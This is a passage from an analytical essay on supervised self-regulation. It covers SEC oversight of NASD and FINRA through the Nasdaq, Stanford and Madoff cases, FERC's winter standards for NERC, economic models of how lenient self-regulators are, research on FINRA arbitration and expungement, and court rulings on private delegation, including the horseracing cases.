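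The SEC had its own warnings in a 1963 study prepared for it, which described dealers in the same market sharing information about customers, shutting out rivals and failing to honour their prices. Yet it opened a formal inquiry only in the fall of 1994, after the academic study, several lawsuits and critical press coverage. "We should have acted sooner," the SEC's chairman said in *Statement by Chairman Arthur Levitt* (Levitt, 1996).

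The SEC's power to approve rules gave investors only partial protection. In 1994, the agency temporarily approved limits on the small-order system, and it later found that market makers had unduly influenced NASD's rules for it. But the SEC resisted NASD's plan to replace the system with one that gave dealers 15 seconds to decline a small order. NASD withdrew the plan in January 1995 without a formal SEC decision.

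### The 14 undertakings

On August 8, 1996, the SEC censured NASD and ordered it to carry out 14 undertakings, most of them within a year. NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings. It also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement, and in return the SEC did not seek a fine. The order, SEC (1996), required changes in who ran NASD and specific fixes to the market.

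Public and other non-industry members had to hold at least half the seats on NASD's board, the boards of its regulatory subsidiaries and six important committees. NASD's staff, instead of committees of brokers, would decide which cases to pursue and which firms to admit. Experienced lawyers would preside over disciplinary hearings, and an internal audit department would report to a committee led by a public governor.

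NASD also had to ban coordination among market makers and retaliation against those who competed. It had two years to build an audit trail showing who had ordered and traded what. It had to repeal or rewrite a rule that tied each dealer's maximum spread to its rivals' spreads, because the rule discouraged dealers from narrowing their spreads. An independent consultant would check NASD's progress for three years.

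Some of the reforms were already under way. A committee that NASD appointed in 1994, led by former senator Warren Rudman, had recommended adding more public members and separating the stock market from its regulator. NASD made both changes in early 1996, while the SEC was still investigating.

The SEC also wrote its own order-handling rules for dealers, which took effect in stages from January 20, 1997, according to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003). The most significant change brought prices from systems such as Instinet into Nasdaq's public quotes, so dealers could no longer offer better prices to each other in private.

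Correction took more than six years from the 1990 committee meeting, but less than three from the first press reports. The SEC dealt with both NASD's governance and the dealers' incentives, so it is hard to tell how much the public seats contributed. The history alone therefore cannot show what would happen without the undertaking on public representation, which FINRA's 2026 request would relax.

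### The Stanford fraud

R. Allen Stanford's brokerage sold investors certificates of deposit from an offshore bank he controlled. The certificates paid high, steady returns. Investors had put in about $7.2 billion by the time the SEC shut the programme down in February 2009. A jury convicted Stanford of fraud in 2012.

FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to find out why its examiners had missed the fraud. Their report, FINRA (2009), found that NASD had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The most detailed was a five-page letter that the SEC's Fort Worth office sent in July 2005. It explained why the bank's supposed investments could not produce such returns, and called the certificates a "possible fraudulent scheme". Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004.

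NASD's Dallas staff opened an investigation but curtailed it because they were unsure whether offshore certificates counted as "securities" under federal law. They charged the firm with advertising violations and fined it $10,000. FINRA did not start a fraud investigation until January 2008, and the Dallas office did not send the SEC's letter to senior managers in Washington until December 2008. FINRA had no central database of complaints, so no one on its staff had seen all the warnings.

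The four governors concluded that the Dallas staff had misunderstood the extent of NASD's authority. NASD regulated the brokerage that sold the certificates, even though it might not have been able to regulate the offshore bank. FINRA's procedures also gave the staff no criteria for sending unusually serious allegations to senior managers.

The SEC had known for longer than NASD. Its inspector general reported in 2010 that, as early as 1997, examiners in its Fort Worth office had suspected a Ponzi scheme, in which new investors' money pays earlier ones. The examiners raised the alarm repeatedly, but the office's enforcement staff made no meaningful effort to investigate until 2005. The SEC could have acted without FINRA. When it referred the case to NASD, both had information that should have led them to act, but sales of the certificates continued for more than three years.

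### The Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff ran a brokerage that FINRA regulated and a fraudulent investment advisory business that it did not. FINRA put investors' losses at $64 billion, which included profits Madoff had invented. FINRA or its predecessor, NASD, examined the brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*.

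Madoff kept the advisory business on a separate floor, with separate bank accounts, and told FINRA that the firm had no customer accounts. The FINRA review found no evidence that FINRA had received tips about the fraud or that the SEC had passed on its suspicions. In Stanford's case, however, NASD had received explicit warnings.

FINRA still missed some clues. Its examiners saw but did not pursue large, recurring payments from Madoff's firm to Cohmad Securities, a related firm that brought in investors. In 2006, the SEC made Madoff register as an investment adviser, and his firm submitted details of the business to a database that FINRA ran under contract. FINRA's examiners did not have direct access to those entries, so they could not easily see that the entries contradicted what Madoff was telling them.

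The four governors called FINRA's lack of authority over investment advisers a fundamental obstacle and recommended that FINRA ask Congress for that authority. They had reason to, but a body explaining its own failure also has an interest in blaming its limited powers. A 2012 House bill that would have put many advisers under a self-regulatory organization did not pass.

The SEC did not have this excuse, because it regulated investment advisers directly. Its inspector general found that it had received "more than ample information" to justify a thorough examination of Madoff (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Inspector General Report*, 2009). SEC staff examined and investigated him several times after receiving detailed complaints, the first in 1992, but missed the fraud.

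A second report from the inspector general's office, SEC (2009), found that SEC examiners had never obtained trading records from an independent source to check Madoff's account statements. Such a check would probably have exposed his fictitious trades. The examiners had also ended their work with many issues unresolved.

FINRA had a similar weakness. Its review recommended that FINRA end its "virtual total reliance" on data from the firms it examined and check that data against records from outside banks and auditors. The governors also supported a new unit to detect fraud and asked managers to present a plan by December 2009. In *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum*, Ketchum accepted that the examination programme needed correcting. He was the NASD executive who had condemned the Nasdaq study in 1994.

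### Frozen power plants in 2011 and 2021

In early February 2011, cold weather caused 210 generating units on the main Texas grid to shut down, run at reduced output or fail to start. The grid's operator, ERCOT, used rotating outages that cut power to about 3.2 million customers to prevent a wider collapse. After a joint investigation, FERC and NERC staff reported in August that pipes, valves and sensors had frozen because many plants had too little insulation or heating.

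Many of the same plants had failed in December 1989. The Texas state utility commission recommended better protection at the time but did not require it, and plants gradually stopped following the advice. The detailed recommendations in the 2011 report were not binding either. NERC followed up in 2012 with a voluntary guideline for preparing generators for winter.

Power plants froze again in the south-central states in January 2018. The following year, FERC and NERC staff recommended a mandatory standard, and NERC began to draft one. It had not finished when a much worse storm hit Texas and neighbouring states in February 2021.

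Across the region, 1,045 generating units failed or could not run at full power. ERCOT ordered cuts of 20,000 megawatts at the worst point, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for days. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, mostly from exposure to the cold.

The joint FERC and NERC report on the storm attributed 44% of the generator failures to frozen equipment and 31% to fuel problems, mainly with natural gas. About four-fifths of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures the plants could withstand according to their owners' figures. A standard that relied on those figures would have missed much of the problem, just as examiners who relied on Madoff's records missed his fraud.

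For eight years after the 2011 report, NERC could have proposed a mandatory standard and FERC could have ordered one, but neither did. FERC's power of approval was no use to the public because NERC submitted no draft for it to reject. FERC's power to issue directives was designed for such a gap, and FERC had used it in 2014 to order the physical security standard.

After the 2021 storm, FERC approved four successive standards on preparing generators for the cold.

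| Standard | NERC filed it | FERC approved it | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-2 | June 2021 | August 2021 | Required owners to have a plan for cold weather and train their staff |
| EOP-012-1 | October 2022 | February 2023 | Required plants to withstand a specified low temperature, based on local records |
| EOP-012-2 | February 2024 | June 2024 | Narrowed the exemptions and shortened the time to comply |
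| EOP-012-3 | April 2025 | September 2025 | Set more objective criteria for exemptions and had NERC check them |

The first of these took effect in April 2023, more than 12 years after the 2011 outages. By then, another storm had forced utilities in the Southeast to cut off customers in December 2022.

FERC was much more demanding once it had drafts to review. It found that EOP-012-1 let owners excuse themselves from protecting a plant by declaring a technical, commercial or operational constraint, and gave NERC a year to fix this. The next version defined the permitted constraints, but FERC still found them too vague and gave NERC nine months to make more changes. NERC's board had to use its special powers to produce the third version, which applied from October 2025, in time for the winter of 2025–26.

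Two rounds of revision kept owners from writing their own exemptions, which is strong evidence that FERC's review can improve a standard. But the revisions added more than two and a half years to the process after FERC had approved the basic requirement.

Even a perfect standard for generators could have prevented only part of the 2021 disaster. Section 215 does not cover gas wells or pipelines, so neither NERC nor FERC could use it to make gas companies protect their equipment from the cold. In 2021, the Texas legislature passed a law requiring winter protection at power plants and some gas facilities.

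### How often supervision fails, and whether agencies do better

These three histories are well documented because they ended so badly, so they cannot show how often supervised private bodies fail. At the time of the 2009 review, FINRA was receiving about 25,000 complaints and tips a year and carrying out some 7,000 examinations. To calculate a failure rate, an analyst would need to know how many of those tips were as strong as the warnings about Stanford, and how many FINRA pursued successfully. There is rarely a public inquiry into a fraud that examiners stop early, and there can be none into a fraud that nobody has discovered.

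Formal sanctions are an unreliable measure of how often SROs fail, because they depend on what the SEC notices and chooses to pursue. The SEC's 1996 report listed four earlier enforcement actions against SROs since 1980, including one against the Chicago Board Options Exchange for failing to enforce its own rules, but the SEC had missed the problems at NASD for years. Statistics on broker misconduct cover many more cases but have their own difficulties.

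Defenders of self-regulation can fairly respond that government agencies fail in the same ways. The SEC regulated Madoff's advisory business directly, received the complaints that FINRA did not, and still missed the fraud. The Texas utility commission, a public body, also relied on voluntary measures after plants froze. InvestmentNews' *Is Schapiro the right person to reform the SEC?* concluded that FINRA had been "as incompetent as the SEC" over Stanford. On that evidence, examinations would not necessarily have been better if the SEC had done FINRA's work itself.

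The defence is weaker for Nasdaq, where NASD's failures favoured the dealers who sat on its committees. By contrast, the SEC's inspector general looked for improper ties between Madoff and the SEC staff who examined him, and found none that had influenced their work. Firms can capture a government agency too, but an agency does not normally let the firms it regulates decide which of their competitors to prosecute.

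Supervision gave the public a second chance to catch problems, but often only after serious harm. Karmel observes that Congress and the SEC have frequently used scandals to impose reforms on SROs, and the Nasdaq case fits that pattern. The cold-weather case fits it too. FERC approved the first mandatory standard six months after the Texas disaster, although its own staff had described the problem ten years earlier.

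## Capture in economic models and in statistical studies

Economic theory predicts that an SRO run for its members will police them less than their customers would want, and that a credible threat of government enforcement can correct much of this. Studies of American brokers find that misconduct is common, that many offenders keep working, and that two of FINRA's procedures have favoured brokers over customers. The studies do not show whether a government agency would have done better in FINRA's place.

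### Why an SRO would choose to be lenient

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an SRO that enforces rules against fraud and cares only about its members' welfare. In the model, a customer gives money to an agent, such as a broker, to invest. Only the agent sees whether the investment turns out well or badly, so a dishonest agent can report a bad result and keep the difference.

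Customers have two protections. The SRO can investigate reports of bad results and punish agents who lied. Customers can also promise the agent a success fee for reporting a good result, set high enough that the agent gains more from honesty than from lying. Investigations are usually cheaper, but the SRO decides how many to carry out.

If the SRO investigates less often, customers have to offer its member agents larger success fees. Agents compete for customers, but competition cannot push the fee below the amount that keeps an agent honest. The SRO can therefore raise its members' income without fixing prices. It keeps some enforcement only because high fees drive some customers away.

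### How the threat of government enforcement works

The illustration below uses numbers from *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014), a laboratory test of the model. An investment returns 200 with a probability of one quarter and 20 otherwise. An agent who lies about a good result keeps 180 if nobody investigates and loses everything if someone does. Each SRO investigation costs 10, which customers pay.

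Agents dislike risk, and the value they place on money rises with its square root. If *p* is the chance of an investigation, an agent will be honest when the square root of the fee is at least (1 − *p*) times the square root of 180. The lowest fee that keeps the agent honest is therefore 180 × (1 − *p*)². Customers differ in what they could earn elsewhere, so more of them invest when this fee is lower.

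| Bad reports the SRO investigates | Success fee | Customers who invest | Members' gain | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

The two gains are on different scales, so figures are comparable only within a column. An SRO free to set its own rate would investigate 32% of bad reports, which is best for its members, but customers would be much better off with 67%.

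Now suppose a government agency sees what the SRO does and can add its own investigations. The agency wants to maximise customers' gain, but each of its investigations costs 40 because it knows less about the industry than the SRO does.

| Bad reports the SRO investigates | Government's best response | Members' gain | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Investigate 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | Investigate another 32% | 10 | 9 |
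| 67% | Do nothing | 11 | 13 |

The SRO now does best by investigating 67% itself. If it investigated less, the government would step in, and the cost of government investigations would drive away customers whom the members want to keep. The government ends up investigating nobody, but the threat that it would nearly doubles customers' gain, from 7 to 13.

The SRO investigates 67% because that is how much the government would investigate if it worked alone. At the SRO's lower cost, customers would prefer about 92%, but the SRO has no reason to investigate that much. If the government's cost rose from 40 to 55, it would investigate only 54% on its own, and the SRO could cut back to match. Above a cost of about 82, the government would investigate less than the SRO would choose to without the threat, so the threat would have no effect.

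An agency that lacks staff or expertise therefore poses a weak threat, even if its legal powers are strong. In the model, the government does nothing both when its threat has worked and when enforcement would take too many resources, so an agency's inactivity is hard to interpret. The SEC's low rate of refusals is similarly ambiguous.

In Van Koten and Ortmann's experiment, 168 participants in Prague played the SRO or the government over ten rounds, with neutral labels for the roles. By the last few rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs made the choices that the theory predicted, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. Participants in the government's role learned quickly, but those in the SRO's role often failed to anticipate the government's response. The experiment supports the model's logic, but the players saw every payoff in a table, and real regulators don't have that information.

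### When the government cannot see what the SRO does

The threat depends on the government knowing how strict the SRO is before it decides what to do. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) instead assumes that the SRO announces a policy and the government can find out only afterwards whether the SRO carried it out.

With the numbers above, if the SRO promises to investigate 67% and the government believes it, the SRO can quietly investigate only 32%, which raises its members' gain from 11 to 17. A government that expects this will start to investigate too, and the SRO will respond by doing even less. The only stable outcome is for the SRO to do nothing and the government to investigate 67%. Customers then gain 6, slightly less than they would from an unsupervised SRO.

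Van Koten concludes that the government must also supervise the SRO, though it may be enough to check that the SRO does what it announced and to punish it if it does not. The SEC can do both, since it inspects FINRA and can sanction it for failing to enforce its rules. Before 1994, the SEC did not know how little NASD was doing about the Nasdaq dealers, so it had no reason to step in.

In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), the same three economists, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, identify a further risk. Customers can punish a suspect agent by taking their business elsewhere. An SRO's investigations can take the place of this penalty, which may leave agents better off and customers worse off.

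These models concern the enforcement of rules, and in them the government threatens to police the members directly. The SEC and FERC can both do that, but an agency that could only veto an SRO's rules could not make this threat.

### Misconduct among brokers

FINRA publishes the employment and disciplinary histories of brokers on its BrokerCheck website. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used these records to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. Many of the 23 kinds of disclosure on the site do not indicate wrongdoing, so the economists counted only six as misconduct, including criminal and regulatory offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour.

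About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. The median settlement with a customer was $40,000, and the mean was $550,000. A quarter or a third of offenders (the paper gives both figures) had offended more than once. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm and place at the same time.

Employers did punish misconduct. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms that paid less and already employed more advisers with records of misconduct. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had such a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

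Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and attract customers who do not know how to check an adviser's history. Misconduct was 19% more common in counties with below-average incomes and education. This weakens the argument that honest firms will insist on strict enforcement to protect the industry's reputation, because some firms seem to do business without a good reputation.

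A lenient SRO could explain why so many offenders keep working. In a later paper, *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2024) estimate that about one adviser in 15 has a history of serious misconduct. If that share applies to FINRA's current registrants, about 43,000 of them have such a history, roughly 230 times the 187 people FINRA barred in 2025.

That ratio overstates FINRA's leniency, because many of the offences are old and a single settled dispute rarely justifies ending someone's career. Annual totals of bars and fines are also poor evidence on their own, because they can fall if FINRA becomes more lenient or if brokers become more honest. Which offenders FINRA bars matters more. Tierney (2024), in *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, found that FINRA gave priority to cases of overt dishonesty and harm to investors, as a regulator serving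 the public would.

Disclosure may help where formal penalties do not. In a 2024 paper, Egan and colleagues compared changes in misconduct across firms and found that publicly naming those with high rates was associated with a 10% fall in misconduct. FINRA already holds the data, so it could publish such a list at little expense, although the firms at the top would be its own members.

### Who chooses the arbitrator

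Almost every brokerage contract requires customers to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. FINRA runs the process, and the arbitrator's decision is legally binding. For a case with one arbitrator, FINRA's computer draws ten names at random. The customer and the firm can each strike up to four, then rank the rest.

The rule gives both sides the same rights, but they do not have the same information. Suppose the ten arbitrators run from 1, the most favourable to customers, to 10, the most favourable to firms. If both sides know this, the firm strikes 1 to 4 and the customer strikes 7 to 10, which leaves 5 and 6. If only the firm knows this, it still strikes 1 to 4, but the customer strikes at random, and those who remain will score 7.5 on average.

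Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, tested for this advantage in roughly 5,000 disputes from 1998 to 2019. They first estimated how generous each arbitrator was. Arbitrators who were one standard deviation (a typical difference) more favourable to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less in the median case. They then compared the arbitrators the parties chose with those on the random lists, and found that arbitrators who favoured the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen than those who favoured customers.

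Unusual features of particular cases probably don't explain the pattern, because it also appeared among arbitrators on the same list. The firms' advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the customer hired a specialist lawyer. Some brokerage firms reportedly keep their own rankings of arbitrators.

The selection process can also change how arbitrators decide cases. They are paid only when the parties choose them, so they have reason to avoid rulings that would lead the side that knows their record to strike them from the list. Egan and colleagues fitted a model of this competition to the data and estimated that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. They attributed about 60% of the difference to firms' skill in striking names and 40% to arbitrators shifting towards the industry to win work.

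According to the model, some reforms meant to help customers would hurt them. Doubling arbitrators' pay would cut the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would compete harder to please firms. Letting each side strike more arbitrators from the list would also lower awards. The economists put the expected payoff from a weak case at only $2,150 before costs, which weakens the industry's usual objection that rules friendlier to customers would encourage baseless claims.

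The 50% gap in selection is stronger evidence than the $60,000 estimate, which depends on assumptions about what arbitrators consider fair. Both findings could arise without anyone at FINRA deliberately favouring the industry. A rule can treat both sides equally on paper and still help the better-informed one, and an SEC official who checked only the text would probably have approved such a rule. The problem became clear only from data on outcomes, and the GAO had found in 2012 that this kind of check was missing.

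### Erasing complaints

Arbitrators also decide brokers' requests to erase complaints from BrokerCheck, a process called expungement. Brokers' advocates defend it because the site publishes unverified allegations, and a false one can damage a career. In *Deleting misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) identified 6,660 requests from 2007 to 2016, equal to about 12% of the allegations customers and firms made. Arbitrators approved 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

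Brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Baseless complaints should not have predicted misconduct, so FINRA's process was removing information that would have helped investors and employers.

The two researchers also tested whether expungement itself caused further misconduct. They used FINRA's random lists of arbitrators, because brokers who win expungement may differ from those who lose, and comparing them directly could mislead. Some brokers drew a lenient list, which made them more likely to win for reasons unrelated to their conduct. If the lists affected later behaviour only by changing who won, comparing brokers with lenient and strict lists shows the effect of winning.

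They found that winning increased the number of later years with new allegations by 0.31, including those that the brokers later got erased. Repeat expungements accounted for much of the increase. The result applies to borderline cases, in which a different list could have changed the decision. One likely reason is that FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely, so a broker with a clean record has less to lose. Winning also made brokers 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firms.

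FINRA gave the researchers the lists, which were not public, and later tightened the process. Under rules the SEC approved in April 2023, a broker who makes a request separately from a customer's case needs the unanimous agreement of three arbitrators. FINRA picks them at random from a special roster of trained arbitrators, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023). The broker can therefore no longer choose a sympathetic arbitrator. Honigsberg and Jacob's data end seven years before the change, so they cannot show whether it worked.

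### The 2026 arbitration dispute

FINRA is now reconsidering arbitration more broadly. In *Regulatory Notice 26-06* (2026), published on March 2, it asked for comments on how to modernise its rules and remove unnecessary burdens. The notice describes FINRA's arbitration system as "a fair and efficient alternative to litigation". According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Asks How to Improve Arbitration Rules* (2026), the topics include how parties select arbitrators, what qualifications arbitrators need, when arbitrators can dismiss a case early, and what to do about awards that firms never pay.

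PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, replied with a 115-page letter opposing most of the ideas. PIABA (2026) argued that they would lead to more dismissals before a hearing and limit the pool of arbitrators, making it more professional but less representative. It also complained that the notice contained dozens of multi-part questions, which large firms could answer much more easily than individual investors. PIABA's members earn their living from these cases, so they have their own interest in keeping claims easy to bring.

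The research gives some support to the concern about the pool. A smaller group of professional arbitrators might depend more on repeat appointments, and in Egan and colleagues' model that dependence makes decisions more favourable to the industry. Random assignment would remove most of the danger. FINRA is only requesting comments in the notice, and it would have to file any resulting rule with the SEC.

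The arbitration review is part of the FINRA Forward programme, which the law firm Bracewell describes in *FINRA Facts and Trends* (2026) as "a significant self-reinvention". Investors' advocates and the industry mostly want opposite changes. PIABA has urged FINRA to reject arbitration reforms proposed by SIFMA, the securities firms' trade group.

### Why NERC's effect is hard to measure

Researchers can count brokers' offences in the thousands, but cascading blackouts are too rare for that kind of study. Suppose blackouts on the scale of those in 1965 and 2003 happen at random about once every 20 years. Even if mandatory standards had no effect, the chance of avoiding one in the 19 years since 2007 would be almost 40%. The absence of another such blackout is therefore weak evidence that the standards work.

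Smaller outages are common enough to study statistically, but many of them start on local lines, which NERC's standards do not cover. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* cites a 2013 White House estimate that weather-related outages alone cost the United States an average of at least $18 billion a year. A change in the weather, or in how utilities protect local lines, could easily hide the effect of a NERC standard.

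A good study would also need a comparison group, but the standards became mandatory across the connected American grid at once. Alaska and Hawaii are exempt, but their small, isolated grids face different risks. Violation counts are hard to interpret because they rise when NERC checks more closely as well as when companies become careless.

Researchers could look for capture at NERC by following specific weak points in its standards from draft to draft and comparing them with later failures. This would be a better test than checking whether companies vote against the standards that would cost them most, because an engineer may oppose a costly standard for being badly designed. The repeated revision of exemptions in the cold-weather standards shows that such weak points exist, but one case is not enough to establish how common they are.

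### Too lenient or too powerful

The studies of arbitration and expungement support the criticism that FINRA favours its members. Other critics argue that FINRA has too much power over its members. In *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued that FINRA is no longer really self-regulatory. Its public-majority board makes it less accountable to the industry than a true SRO would be, and it lacks the safeguards that make a government agency accountable to the public.

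The economic model assumes that an SRO maximises its members' welfare, but Peirce argues that FINRA is unaccountable to the industry. An SRO that its members do not control has less reason to maximise their welfare, so the model's prediction of lax enforcement may not apply to it. FINRA's November 2026 proposal for an industry majority on its board would partly answer Peirce's complaint, but it would also bring FINRA closer to the body that DeMarzo and colleagues described and increase the risk of leniency.

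Small firms have a particular reason to complain about the cost of rules. Suppose a rule costs every firm $50,000 a year to follow. A firm with ten representatives pays $5,000 for each, while a firm with 500 pays $100. Large firms might therefore accept a costly rule that drives out small competitors. The DeMarzo model cannot show this effect because all members in it are alike.

Both criticisms can be true of the same organisation. It can be strict about paperwork, which hurts small firms most, and lenient about conduct that is profitable for large ones. In the 1990s, NASD pursued the market makers' rivals while tolerating the market makers' own violations. Total fines would not reveal such a pattern, so researchers would need to compare penalties for similar offences at firms of different sizes.

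### The missing comparison with a government agency

Proof that FINRA serves customers imperfectly does not show that the SEC would serve them better. The arbitration study compares the current system with a different way of choosing arbitrators, not with the courts. The expungement study compares brokers who won expungement with brokers who were denied it, all under FINRA's rules.

The closest comparison in this research is with investment advisers, whom the SEC regulates directly and who owe their clients a stricter legal duty than brokers do. Egan and colleagues found similar patterns of misconduct among them, which suggests that replacing FINRA with the SEC would not by itself solve the problem. But about 84% of the SEC-registered advisers were also registered with FINRA as brokers, so the two groups overlap heavily. Advisers and brokers also do different work, and a regulator that finds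 more misconduct may just be looking harder.

In theory, whether customers do better under a government regulator or an SRO depends on how much more an investigation costs the government. In the earlier illustration, a government working alone would serve customers better than an unsupervised SRO only if each of its investigations cost less than about 36, compared with the SRO's 10. At the assumed cost of 40, customers gain 6 from the government alone, 7 from the SRO alone, and 13 from an SRO that fears the government. Customers therefore do best under supervised self-regulation in this example, but that result assumes the SRO is four times as efficient as the government. To test that assumption, researchers would need to know what FINRA and the SEC each spend to uncover similar frauds.

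## What the courts require of public supervision

In the economic models, customers gain from supervised self-regulation only if the government can credibly step in. American courts also require the government to have the power to step in, but for a constitutional reason. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private parties may not hold government power unless they are subordinate to public officials. Judges look mainly at what the officials have the power to do, and much less at what they have done. A system can therefore be lawful even if the agency approves almost everything the private body proposes.

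### Two coal laws

A 1935 law let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives set wages and maximum hours that also bound producers who had not agreed. No public official had to approve the terms. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave some companies control over their competitors' businesses.

In 1937, Congress passed a new law that let coal producers propose prices, which a federal commission could "approve, disapprove, or modify." The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). In *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals draws from these cases the general rule that a private body may help an agency as long as the agency keeps ultimate authority over how the law works.

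The two coal laws also covered different subjects, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the commission's powers. A recent dispute over horseracing comes closer to isolating it.

### Horseracing as a near-experiment

In 2020, Congress replaced 38 state systems for regulating thoroughbred racing with a national one. A private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, writes and enforces rules on doping and track safety, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. Congress copied much of the law that governs FINRA but left out the power to override the private body's rules. The FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, and it could only recommend changes to existing rules. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026), a judge on the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals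 court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, recounts that when people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's views.

That court struck the system down in November 2022. The next month, Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, borrowing the wording of the SEC's power over FINRA. In early January 2023, the FTC ratified its earlier approvals, so the industry faced largely the same rules. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, upheld the amended system for writing rules in 2023, and the Eighth and Fifth Circuits agreed in 2024.

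The private body, the agency and most of the rules stayed the same, and only the agency's legal power changed. For the Fifth Circuit, the FTC's power to override the private body's rules therefore made a previously unlawful system lawful. The FTC did not have to show that it had ever rewritten a rule or intended to.

The FTC still has to approve or reject a proposal within 60 days of publishing it, and it can rewrite only rules that the Authority has already issued. Opponents pointed out that a rule the FTC dislikes could therefore bind people while the FTC goes through the slower process of changing it. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits answered that the FTC could prevent this, for example by delaying when new rules take effect.

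That answer was enough because the opponents had brought a facial challenge, which contests every application of a law and fails if the law can be applied lawfully in some cases. A horse owner harmed during the gap could still bring an "as-applied" challenge, which concerns only that owner's case.

### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service in poor and rural areas. A private company helps manage the fund and produces the financial projections that the FCC uses to set the payments.

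The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC kept control. According to Duncan, the Court relied on four features: the FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, the company makes no policy, the company must follow the FCC's directions, and the FCC can review the company's actions afresh.

This ruling supports FINRA less than it might seem to, because the SEC does not appoint FINRA's board or approve its budget, and FINRA makes a great deal of policy. FERC approves NERC's budget but does not choose its trustees. However, the Court did not say that a lawful system needs all four features. When Texas pointed out that the FTC neither appoints the horseracing authority's board nor approves its budget, the Fifth Circuit replied that the FTC's final say over the rules mattered far more.

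The ruling also means that automatic approval of a FINRA rule after a missed deadline is probably constitutional, although a rule of conduct involves much more policy than the financial projections in this case. Under FCC regulations, the company's projections count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days after publishing them. The Court was satisfied that the FCC had a chance to review the projections and revise them if necessary.

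### The split over enforcement

On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court sent the horseracing cases back to the three appeals courts to reconsider. The two that have ruled again still agree about rule-writing but disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches and impose fines, and under the statute the FTC reviews a penalty only after the Authority imposes it.

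In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit found that this review, together with the FTC's power to rewrite the Authority's procedures, was enough to defeat a facial challenge. The FTC could use that power to require its own permission for every enforcement action. The Authority had recently proposed a rule that would require it to get FTC approval before issuing a subpoena or filing a civil lawsuit.

In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit again declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional. It held that the FTC cannot use its own rules to change a division of labour that Congress wrote into the statute. Duncan compared the system to a city where private car enthusiasts enforce the law by stopping and ticketing speeding drivers, while the police review the fines later.

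He also described a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it. By June 2026, the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

The Sixth Circuit has the better answer to a facial challenge, because the FTC could closely supervise at least some cases. But the Fifth Circuit more accurately describes what happens to a person under investigation, who may pay a fine or settle before any public official looks at the case.

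The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the law remained in force in Texas and Mississippi in July 2026, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), a summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons. The Authority planned to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. Thornton's *Anti-HISA Lawsuit By Three States Asks For Yet Another Go* (2026) reports that Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana had already petitioned the Court to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling. The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again.

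### Expulsion before SEC review

FINRA's enforcement has a stronger legal basis than the horseracing authority's. The SEC can investigate and punish brokers itself, revoke FINRA's registration, and remove FINRA's directors for cause. Duncan notes that the FTC has no such powers over horseracing, but he expresses no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. Appeals courts upheld the securities system several times between 1952 and 1982. The Sixth Circuit reads those cases as approving both the rules and their enforcement, while Duncan argues that none of those courts considered whether a private body may hold executive power.

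In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine, a brokerage, through an expedited process until the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. An expulsion stays in force during SEC review unless the SEC orders otherwise, and an expelled brokerage has to shut down, so a later review could be an "academic exercise".

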